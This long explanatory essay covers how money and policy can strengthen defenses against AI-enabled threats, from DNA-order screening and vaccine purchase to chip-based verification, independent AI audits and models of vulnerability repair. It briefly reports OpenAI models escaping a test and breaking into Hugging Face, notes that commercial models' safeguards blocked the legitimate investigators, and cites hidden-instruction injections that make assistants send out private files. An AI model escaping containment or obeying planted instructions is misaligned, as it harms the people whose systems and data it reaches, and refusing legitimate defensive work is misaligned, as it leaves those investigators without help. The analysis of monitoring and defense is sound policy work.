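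The prizes in the DHS contest total $999,990, about a thirtieth of the prize money in DARPA's contest for automatic software repair. DARPA required its finalists to release their systems to the public, while entrants in the DHS contest keep the intellectual property they bring to it. DHS describes the contest as a first step, so its size is weak evidence of what the department will eventually spend. The kind of software DHS is seeking also needs a steady supply of samples, which depends on programs like the CDC's.

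### Who checks DNA orders?

Researchers can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by mail. Many companies compare each order with a list of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is, to keep people from ordering the parts of a deadly virus. This screening is close to a weakest-link good, because a customer can try another company if one refuses.

If every company catches a dangerous order 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, someone who tries ten companies has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one order through (1 − 0.95^10). Getting an order through is even easier if one company doesn't screen at all. The careful companies could catch many more of these orders by telling one another whom they had refused.

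In Varian's model of weakest-link goods, identical firms spend enough because each one suffers from its own carelessness. DNA companies don't fit that model, because a company that skips screening saves money on every order but would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a pandemic. Some companies screen anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but competition discourages it.

US rules require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that meet screening standards, but much of the remaining market relies on voluntary practice. Screening lists can also miss a sequence that someone has changed enough, perhaps with AI, while keeping its harmful function. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require every US company to screen for what a sequence does, and would restrict imports from foreign companies that don't meet similar standards. They would also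 check buyers of machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. They suggest tax refunds or subsidies for the cost, but their proposal is mostly regulation. Subsidizing better screening at companies that are already careful would do little to improve screening at careless ones.

### Buying vaccines before they exist

A vaccine's design is close to a best-shot good, but its doses are not, because each one protects mainly the person who receives it and someone has to manufacture billions of them.

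Chinese scientists shared the Covid virus's genome on January 10, 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled on a vaccine design three days later. Trials and factories took most of the time and money. A cautious company builds its factory after trials have shown that the vaccine works.

Suppose the factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has a one-in-three chance of success. Building early wastes the $500 million two times in three, an expected loss of $333 million. If the vaccine works, people get it six months sooner. The company will take that risk only if the head start would earn it at least $1 billion. If six months less of a pandemic is worth $100 billion to the public, the expected public gain is $33 billion, a hundred times the expected loss.

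Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, took on much of this risk. It supported several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, by paying for trials and manufacturing and by ordering doses. Moderna received about $955 million for development and an order for 100 million doses worth about $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no US development money, but in July the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if regulators authorized the vaccine. They authorized both vaccines in December, eleven months after the virus's genome was published. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the fastest before then, took about four years.

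Some of the bets failed. The government promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion, and Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion, for vaccines that US regulators never authorized. Accepting such failures is reasonable for a best-shot good, because if six candidates each have an independent one-in-three chance of success, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one will succeed.

Lalani and colleagues estimated in *The BMJ* in 2023 that the US government had spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer make, by March 2022. About $29.2 billion of that bought doses. Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that all Covid vaccines together prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, based on officially reported deaths. Other countries paid for many of those vaccines. But if US spending accounted for even a tenth of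 the lives saved, the government spent about $22,000 per life, while US agencies commonly value preventing a death at over $10 million.

Pfizer's refusal of development money is the best evidence that companies would have acted anyway. But Pfizer had a large business to draw on and could expect governments to buy any vaccine that worked. Its partner BioNTech accepted up to €375 million from the German government, and both vaccines relied on years of publicly funded research. Private companies did much of the work and took some of the risk, but public buyers provided most of the demand.

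Advance purchase can also work without an emergency or a single government in charge. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidize vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcus, a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers had to supply doses for years at no more than $3.50 each, and the fund paid a bonus on the early doses. Kremer, Levin and Snyder reported in 2020 that the program had helped immunize over 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The first vaccines it bought were already far along in development, so the program is better evidence that purchase commitments expand production than that they lead to inventions.

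### Filters that partly pay for themselves

Air filtration needs less public support than surveillance because the buyer keeps part of the benefit. Suppose a filter costs an office $1,000 a year and prevents five staff infections that would each have cost the employer $300 in lost work. The employer saves $1,500, so it has a reason to buy the filter. A clinic that puts the same filter in its waiting room and prevents five infections among patients may recover almost nothing. In both places, the people who stay healthy also avoid infecting others, but neither the employer nor the clinic earns anything from that.

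Air filters work on any airborne virus, including one nobody has noticed yet, so they don't depend on surveillance. Grants or building rules could focus on schools, clinics and buses, where many strangers share the air and the owner gains little from filtering it.

### Private programs and public failures

Charities and universities pay for some surveillance. WastewaterSCAN, a program based at Stanford and Emory universities, has used philanthropic money to monitor sewage in many American cities. The nonprofit SecureBio runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an untargeted sequencing project. Before the 2026 World Cup, Georgetown University and the hospital company MedStar Health planned to combine data from sewage, hospitals and host cities, FedScoop reported. Rosalind Biodefense gives defenders access to AI models they might not otherwise have.

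These efforts show that a central government needn't do everything, and some of them tried new methods before federal programs did. But none can replace a permanent national network, because the World Cup will end, donors change their priorities, and access to a model doesn't provide samples. Even the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund that the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust helped start in 2017, got more than half of its first $460 million from governments.

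Public agencies can also delay the response to a pandemic. In early 2020, the only Covid test that US regulators had authorized came from the CDC, and contamination during manufacturing made its results unreliable. University and commercial laboratories could make working tests, but until late February they needed emergency authorization to use them on patients. South Korea found its first case on the same day as the United States and had the same technology. It had set up emergency rules in advance, so it could quickly bring in both private and public laboratories. It contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown.

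## Who would build the tools for checking that AI rules are kept?

A health agency can start testing sewage whenever it has the money, but verification, which means checking that an AI developer or a country keeps a rule, is useful only once a rule exists. Governments have adopted few rules for the most advanced AI. Step 2 of the back-door argument predicts that separate actors will pay for too little verification. They do seem to, but free riding explains only part of the shortage, because the people who could build these tools also mostly lack customers.

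### Counting chips and hours

Developers train leading AI models on thousands of specialized chips for months. Few companies make these chips, so governments can track the chips more easily than software, which anyone can copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers report their chip use truthfully and follow the rules. They also have to make sure that nobody is secretly running a large number of chips.

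*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how a data center could show that it hadn't carried out a forbidden training run. The data center would keep a log of what its chips did, let inspectors check the log, and show that the hours left unexplained were too few for such a run.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. A forbidden run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips working for three months. A data center with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours over the same three months, so its operator must account for at least 68 percent of them to show that no forbidden run took place. A country with ten such centers must account for 97 percent, because a developer could spread one run across all ten. If better methods let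 developers train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the operations, the figure rises to 99.7 percent.

AI training methods are improving quickly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. One forum user, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), called this "really bad news" for proposed agreements that rely on checking computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. That measure leaves out the later stage, which teaches models to solve problems and write code, and Kaplan warns that basing a limit on it has drawbacks.

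An agreement might also require safety tests before release. Inspectors would then need proof that the model a developer tested is the one its customers use, and the developer would want to give that proof without handing over the model. Some chips can already run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read, so they could run an agreed test and release only the result. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon but doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

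### Which methods are ready?

Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers to count chips and install cameras if governments let them in. Chips could also report their location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers from the server. But anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the chipmaker Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays.

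Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the work in a developer's log and compare the results with those recorded. If 2 percent of the entries are false, rerunning 150 randomly chosen entries gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false one. But the developer's work is secret, so both sides would first have to build a computing center that neither could use to spy on the other.

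A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with chips outside the group. This would hinder large training runs much more than answering questions, because an answer is only a few kilobytes of text, while training a model with a trillion parameters across many groups can mean exchanging terabytes at each step. Scher and Thiergart think this method would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code.

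A more ambitious design, called FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor compares the chip's memory with the work the developer has declared, and its enclosure can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it.

The table combines judgments from Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what such hardware can do.

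| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Where declared chips are | Usable now, with access |
| Cloud records, power monitoring and trade data | Roughly how much computing goes on | Usable now |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Almost any violation | Nearly ready, but effectiveness unclear |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Whether chips do the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version, as of 2024 |
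| Meters and off-switches built into chips, and proofs of how a developer trained a model | Size of training runs (off-switches also stop them) | Research stage |

Scher and Thiergart published their two-year estimate in November 2024. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed FlexHEG among the technologies that most needed investment. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both built-in and add-on devices until researchers make substantial progress.

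The cost of checking depends heavily on whether countries can keep the chips they have. Suppose a country owns a million AI chips worth $30,000 each. Replacing them with more secure ones would cost $30 billion, while adding a $1,000 device to each would cost $1 billion. Inspection can be much cheaper. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, spends roughly €150 million a year on verification worldwide. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews each of the agency's methods to see which could work for AI.

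Inspectors who count chips learn little about new ideas, which can make the same chips far more productive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with limits on the research itself. Researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor computing use and those few people. But monitoring researchers is much more intrusive than counting chips.

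### No agreement, no customers

Governments hesitate to limit their own AI if they can't tell whether a rival is doing the same. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether countries can verify it. But few people have a reason to pay for verification tools until there is an agreement.

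Suppose a monitoring device would cost $200 million to develop and earn its maker $1 billion if an agreement required it. A company that sees a 10 percent chance of an agreement expects to earn $100 million, so it doesn't build the device. Even if a working device would raise the chance to 15 percent, the company would expect only $150 million. But if the agreement is worth $100 billion to the countries that join, the extra five percentage points are worth $5 billion to them, 25 times the development cost.

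In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. They can sustain it as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, and the other would have less time to respond. In one version of the model, where both countries also do verified safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The dates depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why cheaper monitoring tools matter even to countries that already want an agreement.

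The people building these tools also have to guess what an agreement would require. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals, which combine many different methods of checking and enforcement. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would need to establish the same facts to check most rules, including which models, data and code an AI developer used, so this problem may be smaller than it looks.

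The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. Around 1960, before any treaty limited them, it began paying for research on how to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The agency now called DARPA managed the program, which eventually equipped about 120 seismic stations around the world. The 1963 test ban still left out underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on inspections. Governments can therefore fund verification tools before an agreement exists, but good instruments don't guarantee that one will follow. The spending had another benefit in the meantime, since the stations greatly improved the study of earthquakes.

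Companies already buy chips with some of the security features that AI verification needs, because those features protect data from hackers. A government could also use many of the same verification tools to enforce its own laws. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI security institutes, charities or DARPA fund the parts with no other buyer. None of these funders would have to control AI development. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) would assign the work to a US government project that had taken over the development of artificial general intelligence, but takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

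### Can members keep the benefits to themselves?

Some benefits of verification would be hard to withhold. A government won't trust a monitoring device that its engineers can't take apart, so Baker and colleagues want researchers to publish the designs of key security hardware. Anyone could then copy them. Countries outside an agreement would also be safer if its members built fewer dangerous models.

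Members could keep other benefits for themselves. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to over a dozen countries. If sellers could verify how customers use the chips, the government could allow sales to countries that accept monitoring and block sales to the rest. Economists use the term "club good" for something that members share but outsiders can't use. Access to chips would give countries a reason to accept inspections, and the chance to sell to more customers might give chipmakers a reason to pay for the tools.

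Free riding is also a weak explanation when an agreement depends mainly on the United States and China. If each stood to gain $50 billion, either would benefit even if it paid the whole $200 million for the device. But each would suspect a hidden flaw in anything the other had built alone. The two governments would have to test the tools together, since no higher authority could do it for them. Central provision, as described in step 3, is therefore unavailable for the agreement that most needs verification.

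### A law that creates customers

A government can avoid the circular problem at home because it doesn't need a rival's consent to impose a rule. Illinois adopted such a rule in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The law covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

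The auditor must have experience with the safety of such models, or employ people who do. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. Developers pay for the audits and share the state agency's administrative costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If eight companies each spent $4 million a year, auditors would have a $32 million market at almost no public expense. Because developers would need audits every year, auditors could count on continuing demand when they hired staff and developed better methods.

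More demand may follow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license and oversee the auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system.

Six companies have also agreed to hire auditors without a law requiring it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are the current participants in a September 29, 2026, accord with the White House. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent board members (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, the companies set a December 31 deadline for creating the internal teams and hiring the auditors, according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.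 They also promised to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027.

These auditors could start a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect. But the commitments are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, before any audit is finished.

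### What can an auditor verify?

An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has published and followed the plan for managing catastrophic risks that the law requires. The auditor can examine internal documents and controls that outsiders never see, and must report any material departure from the requirements. But each developer sets its own risk thresholds, so a company with a lax plan can pass by following it. The fines are also modest. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

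The 10^26 threshold leaves another gap because, by Kaplan's account, most Claude models from 2026 fall below it. The law wouldn't count them as frontier models even where they advanced the frontier. A company that has trained a model above the threshold still needs an annual audit, but its plan has to cover only models above the threshold. The law also doesn't require auditors to search for undisclosed data centers, which inspectors would do under an international agreement.

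The public will see less than the auditor. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the published report, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to trust METR for the rest.

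Auditors could also check how companies divide their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every task its chips perform and publish the totals. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of computing power it uses to make AI more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent. They concede that their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. Even if a company could hide 6 percent of all its computing, most of the cut in capability work would be real.

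Auditors who depend on a company for repeat business may go easy on it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Illinois bans tying auditors' pay to the result of an audit but still lets AI developers choose their auditors. A state agency could assign the auditors instead and charge developers the cost, which would give it a small role in coordinating audits.

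### Chips with an off-switch

A chip that reports its activity reveals a great deal about its users' work to whoever receives the reports. If it also accepts remote commands, whoever issues them can disable the chips of a rival, a critic or an entire country. Someone who opposes central control of AI could reasonably fear these tools more than the violations they would detect.

Baker and colleagues propose several limits to reduce the danger. Monitoring would cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exclude home computers and most university laboratories. Devices would check for violations without revealing the developer's models or data. If a device could also enforce a rule, several parties would have to approve its use. Governments could also choose tools that only observe, such as a power meter on a cable, which can't turn a chip off.

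The limit on scale may be hard to keep. If dangerous models take less computing power to train each year, inspectors will have to monitor smaller and smaller projects. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may already need to watch relatively small data centers, because a government could secretly combine several for one training run.

Vitalik Buterin's d/acc program aims to avoid concentrations of power, but *d/acc* (2025) proposes an off-switch in case legal liability proves too weak. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval every week. The switch is meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years if AI seems about to cause a catastrophe.

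The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could only stop all the machines or none. They couldn't cut off one company or exempt a favored army. The system wouldn't cover consumer hardware, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to laptops.

If all three signatures are required, any one body can halt the world's industrial AI, deliberately or by accident. Even if each signed on time in 99.9 percent of weeks, there would be a 14 percent chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year. A body could also threaten to withhold its signature to win an unrelated concession. Requiring only two of the three would make accidents very rare, but one body could no longer stop a dangerous project that the other two wanted to continue.

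Buterin calls the switch a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He wants to use the time it provides to strengthen defenses against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

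## Can enough investment make defense win?

The shortfalls in software repair, disease surveillance and verification suggest that defense needs money to win, but they don't show that money is enough. A hospital that can't afford an engineer to install software repairs needs money, for example, but even with it the hospital remains vulnerable if attackers arrive before the engineer has finished or if nobody knows how to repair the flaw.

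### The adaptation buffer

Turning money into protection takes time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer". It starts when a dangerous capability first appears in a leading AI model and ends when that capability is widely available. In between, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

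The buffer ends because any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce, even as the best models get more expensive to train. Training methods and chips improve, and developers copy what worked for others. Suppose a model that could help a novice hack a power grid costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. Four years later, someone could train an equally capable model for about $1.2 million.

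A government can find out who is training the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous data centers. But it would have to watch more and smaller computers every year to keep anyone from ever getting the power-grid model. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors must worry about anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

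Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, which delays the spread of the capability. Preparations can start sooner if researchers forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much AI models help people make biological weapons. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens.

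### How long does the buffer last?

One way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months on October 16, 2026. The leading open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of only four months in general ability since the start of the year. They may therefore be further behind at hacking than at other work, although the estimates use different tests.

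Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that leading open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks and seven months behind on attacks on simulated networks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

AISI also found that open-weight models did the same work for less money. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar skill released five months later. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, and DeepSeek cost 28 cents.

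If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, then by around the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. That date is uncertain because AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that closed ones made in 2026. Its findings also apply only to hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

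Developers of open-weight models can extend the buffer a little. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Can defenses arrive in time?

Some defenses fit into a buffer of six months, and others take years.

| Defense | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Fixing a software flaw that attackers already use | 43 days (median) |
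| Developing and authorizing the first Covid vaccines | 11 months |
| Bringing untargeted sequencing to every US sewage-monitoring site | 5 years (proposed deadline) |
| Replacing public-key encryption | 8 years to set the first standards, then about 10 for US federal agencies to adopt them |

Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the source of the 43-day figure, reports that it used to be 32 days and that attackers now exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a day on average. Even a repair that fits easily into the buffer can therefore leave an organization exposed for weeks. Work on the slower defenses has to start before anyone has built the dangerous model.

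Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that defenders with early access to a model will finish in time. They have to put their protection in place before attackers obtain a comparable model and before the developer releases the original to everyone. The chance is

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years. The rate μ is 1 divided by the average number of years that defenders need, and λ is the corresponding rate for attackers seeking a substitute.

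Suppose attackers need six months on average, and the head start also lasts six months. Defenders who need two months on average have a 74 percent chance of finishing in time, but those who need two years have only a 14 percent chance. Doubling the head start to a year raises the slow defenders' chance only to 18 percent, because attackers may meanwhile steal a model or get one from another developer. Halving the time the slow defenders need raises their chance to 26 percent.

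These figures probably overstate how well slow defenders do. The formula assumes they are equally likely to finish in any given week, but a water company with two years of work ahead of it will almost never finish in the first six months.

Keeping models private can also slow defenders down. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Aspen Digital recounts that Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial AI models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The investigators used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

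In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare defenders' early access to AI to a pandemic lockdown. China's "zero Covid" policy kept the virus out for about two years. But its vaccines were weaker than the mRNA ones and many old people didn't take them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. Early access will be similarly wasted if defenders don't use the time to protect themselves.

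Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to back a large program that would choose which defenders to help first, turn AI models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. A US health research agency, ARPA-H, is already spending over $40 million on automated tools for finding and repairing flaws in hospitals' systems. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) predicts that the market will at least partly meet leading companies' security needs, because these companies have valuable secrets and users' trust to protect.

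Some steps are hard to speed up with money. Training security staff could take years even if hospitals offered higher pay. A quicker approach is to give better tools to the cloud and security companies that already protect thousands of organizations.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that defensive AI can't close the gap in time. The evidence so far is less bleak. Britain's cybersecurity agency judged that good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw in autumn 2026, although attackers will have stronger models next year.

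### Finding every weakness

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out when repeated testing and repair will remove every weakness from an AI system. A weakness here is an input that makes the system misbehave, such as a document with hidden instructions that trick an AI assistant into sending private files to an outsider.

Suppose a system has N weaknesses and testers have at least a chance ε of finding each one in every round. A given weakness survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t. To push that chance below δ, it is enough to run

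t ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε

rounds. With 1,000 weaknesses and a 5 percent chance of finding each, 231 rounds give 99 percent confidence that none remain. At 10 percent, it takes 116 rounds.

If a round takes a day, 231 days is longer than a buffer of six and a half months, while 116 days leaves nearly three months to spare. Spending that doubles the chance of discovery could therefore decide whether defenders finish in time. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

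- The system has a fixed, finite number of weaknesses.
- Testers have at least the stated chance of finding every remaining weakness in each round, however obscure it is.
- Developers successfully repair each reported weakness before the next round.
- Later updates don't undo earlier repairs.

Real projects often don't meet these conditions. For example, the open-source developers who received reports from Project Glasswing had repaired only about one flaw in eight by November. Majumdar and Chavan also point out that further training can undo an AI model's protections. If half the repairs fail but do no harm, the chance of removing a weakness falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and the guarantee takes 461 rounds instead of 231.

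The quality of repairs can matter more than the amount of testing. Suppose testers try one of 1,000 harmful inputs at random each round, and developers block only that input. Blocking all 1,000 would take about 7,500 rounds on average. If the inputs belong to 10 equally large families and each repair blocks a whole family, it would take about 29 rounds. In ordinary software, for example, a programming language that automatically checks the length of every read prevents a whole class of flaws like Heartbleed.

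The guarantee fails when new weaknesses keep appearing. AI systems that accept longer conversations or use more tools give attackers new things to try. Testers will eventually find any given weakness if they keep looking and repairs hold, but there may always be another they haven't found. If developers add one weakness per round and testers have a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round, about 20 will be open at any time. An attacker needs only one of these, and doubling the testers' chance of finding each weakness would still leave about 10.

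### Making attacks unprofitable

Defenders don't have to remove every weakness if their attackers are after money. In another part of Majumdar and Chavan's paper, the defender chooses how much to spend, and the attacker then decides how hard to look for a way in. The attacker gives up if

m · μ ≥ v · r/c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses before an attack, and μ is now the rate at which it ends a break-in. The attacker gains v for each unit of time inside the system, r measures how quickly effort uncovers a weakness, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. If AI halves c, the defender can restore the balance by finding weaknesses and ending break-ins about 41 percent faster each, since 1.41 × 1.41 is roughly 2.

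Fully deterring an attacker can cost more than it saves. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, the defender does best by accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in. Its spending and expected losses then total 3.03 units, compared with 3.43 for full deterrence.

That calculation leaves out harm to other people. If a break-in cost outsiders more than half as much as it cost the defender, deterrence would be cheaper for the defender and outsiders combined. A subsidy could then pay for protection that the defender wouldn't buy alone, such as security for a clinic whose patients bear most of the harm from a data leak.

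Deterrence doesn't work on an attacker who places almost unlimited value on success, such as someone who wants to destroy civilization, so defenses must be able to stop the attack itself.

### When destruction keeps the advantage

Bostrom gives two reasons why speeding up protective technologies isn't a complete answer. Protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon it is meant to stop. Destruction may also keep the advantage even after both kinds of technology are fully developed. He suggests that adequate protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible, in which case the world would be permanently vulnerable to them if they were easy to make.

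Investment can still delay harm in such cases. Bostrom notes that, for several years, using a dangerous technology might require specialized equipment and training that an average person lacks. During those years, laboratories could screen their staff more carefully while others worked on lasting countermeasures.

A rich defender can also survive a very unfavorable balance. If stopping an attack costs 100 times as much as mounting it, a government can stop a terrorist group with $1 million by spending $100 million. But if AI allows 1,000 such groups to prepare different attacks, each needing its own countermeasure, the government would have to spend $100 billion. Investment is completely ineffective only when no countermeasure exists, but a defender can run out of money even when countermeasures do exist.

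### Repairs that help attackers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defensive research can also help attackers. For example, a software fix can reveal the flaw it repairs.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox, and the model turned 8 of them into working attacks without human help. It also built 8 attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Those attacks gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, which does similar work. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that the model had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

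Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. The delay gives less protection once an AI model can reconstruct the bug from the repaired code.

Whether publishing a fix does more good than harm depends on how many people install it before attackers can use the flaw. Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, and attackers have a 20 percent chance of finding it on their own. Not publishing a fix exposes 200,000 computers on average. Now suppose attackers are certain to learn about the flaw from the fix. If 5 percent of users install it too late, publishing exposes 50,000 computers. If 30 percent do, it exposes 300,000, which is worse than not publishing. As AI makes attackers more likely to find flaws on their own,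 the case for publishing gets stronger, and so does the case for paying to get fixes installed quickly.

Biology has similar problems, and defenses against biological threats can't be updated quickly. Research on which mutations help a virus evade a vaccine can lead to a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Someone could use the published results to make the virus long before factories could produce a new vaccine.

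### Countryland builds a wall

Better defenses can also make a conflict more likely. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay from the blog The Course Correct, criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the idea that safety from new technologies mainly requires speeding up defensive ones. It accepts that such work will do some good, but argues that people concerned about catastrophes rely on it too much and pay too little attention to political institutions.

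In the essay's example, which uses imaginary countries, Countryland has to spend three times what Nationplace spends on defense to invade that mountainous country (3:1). Nationplace has to spend only a sixth of what Countryland spends on defense to invade it (1:6). The essay multiplies these ratios to get a "compound" balance of 1:2 and concludes that both countries have an incentive to attack.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratios alone, because they compare one country's costs with the other's, while a country choosing between attack and defense has to compare its own costs of each. In the table below, both ratios are fixed and Nationplace's attack costs $1 billion, so Countryland's defense always costs $6 billion. Nationplace's cost of defense varies, and Countryland's cost of attack varies with it.

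| Nationplace's cost of defense | Countryland's cost of attack | Who finds attack cheaper than defense? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Countryland |
| $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | Both |
| $3 billion | $9 billion | Nationplace |

A compound ratio below 1 means that at least one country finds attack cheaper than defense, but not necessarily that every country does. The essay's warning is still partly justified, because one attacker is enough to start a war.

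Countryland then builds walls along its borders, which bring the ratio for Nationplace's attack to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1. But the third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon, which it has never used on Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back home. The walls reduce that danger, so Stateground becomes more likely to attack. The essay gives this conflict a balance of 1:50, averages it with 3:1, and arrives at about 1:4 for the whole region.

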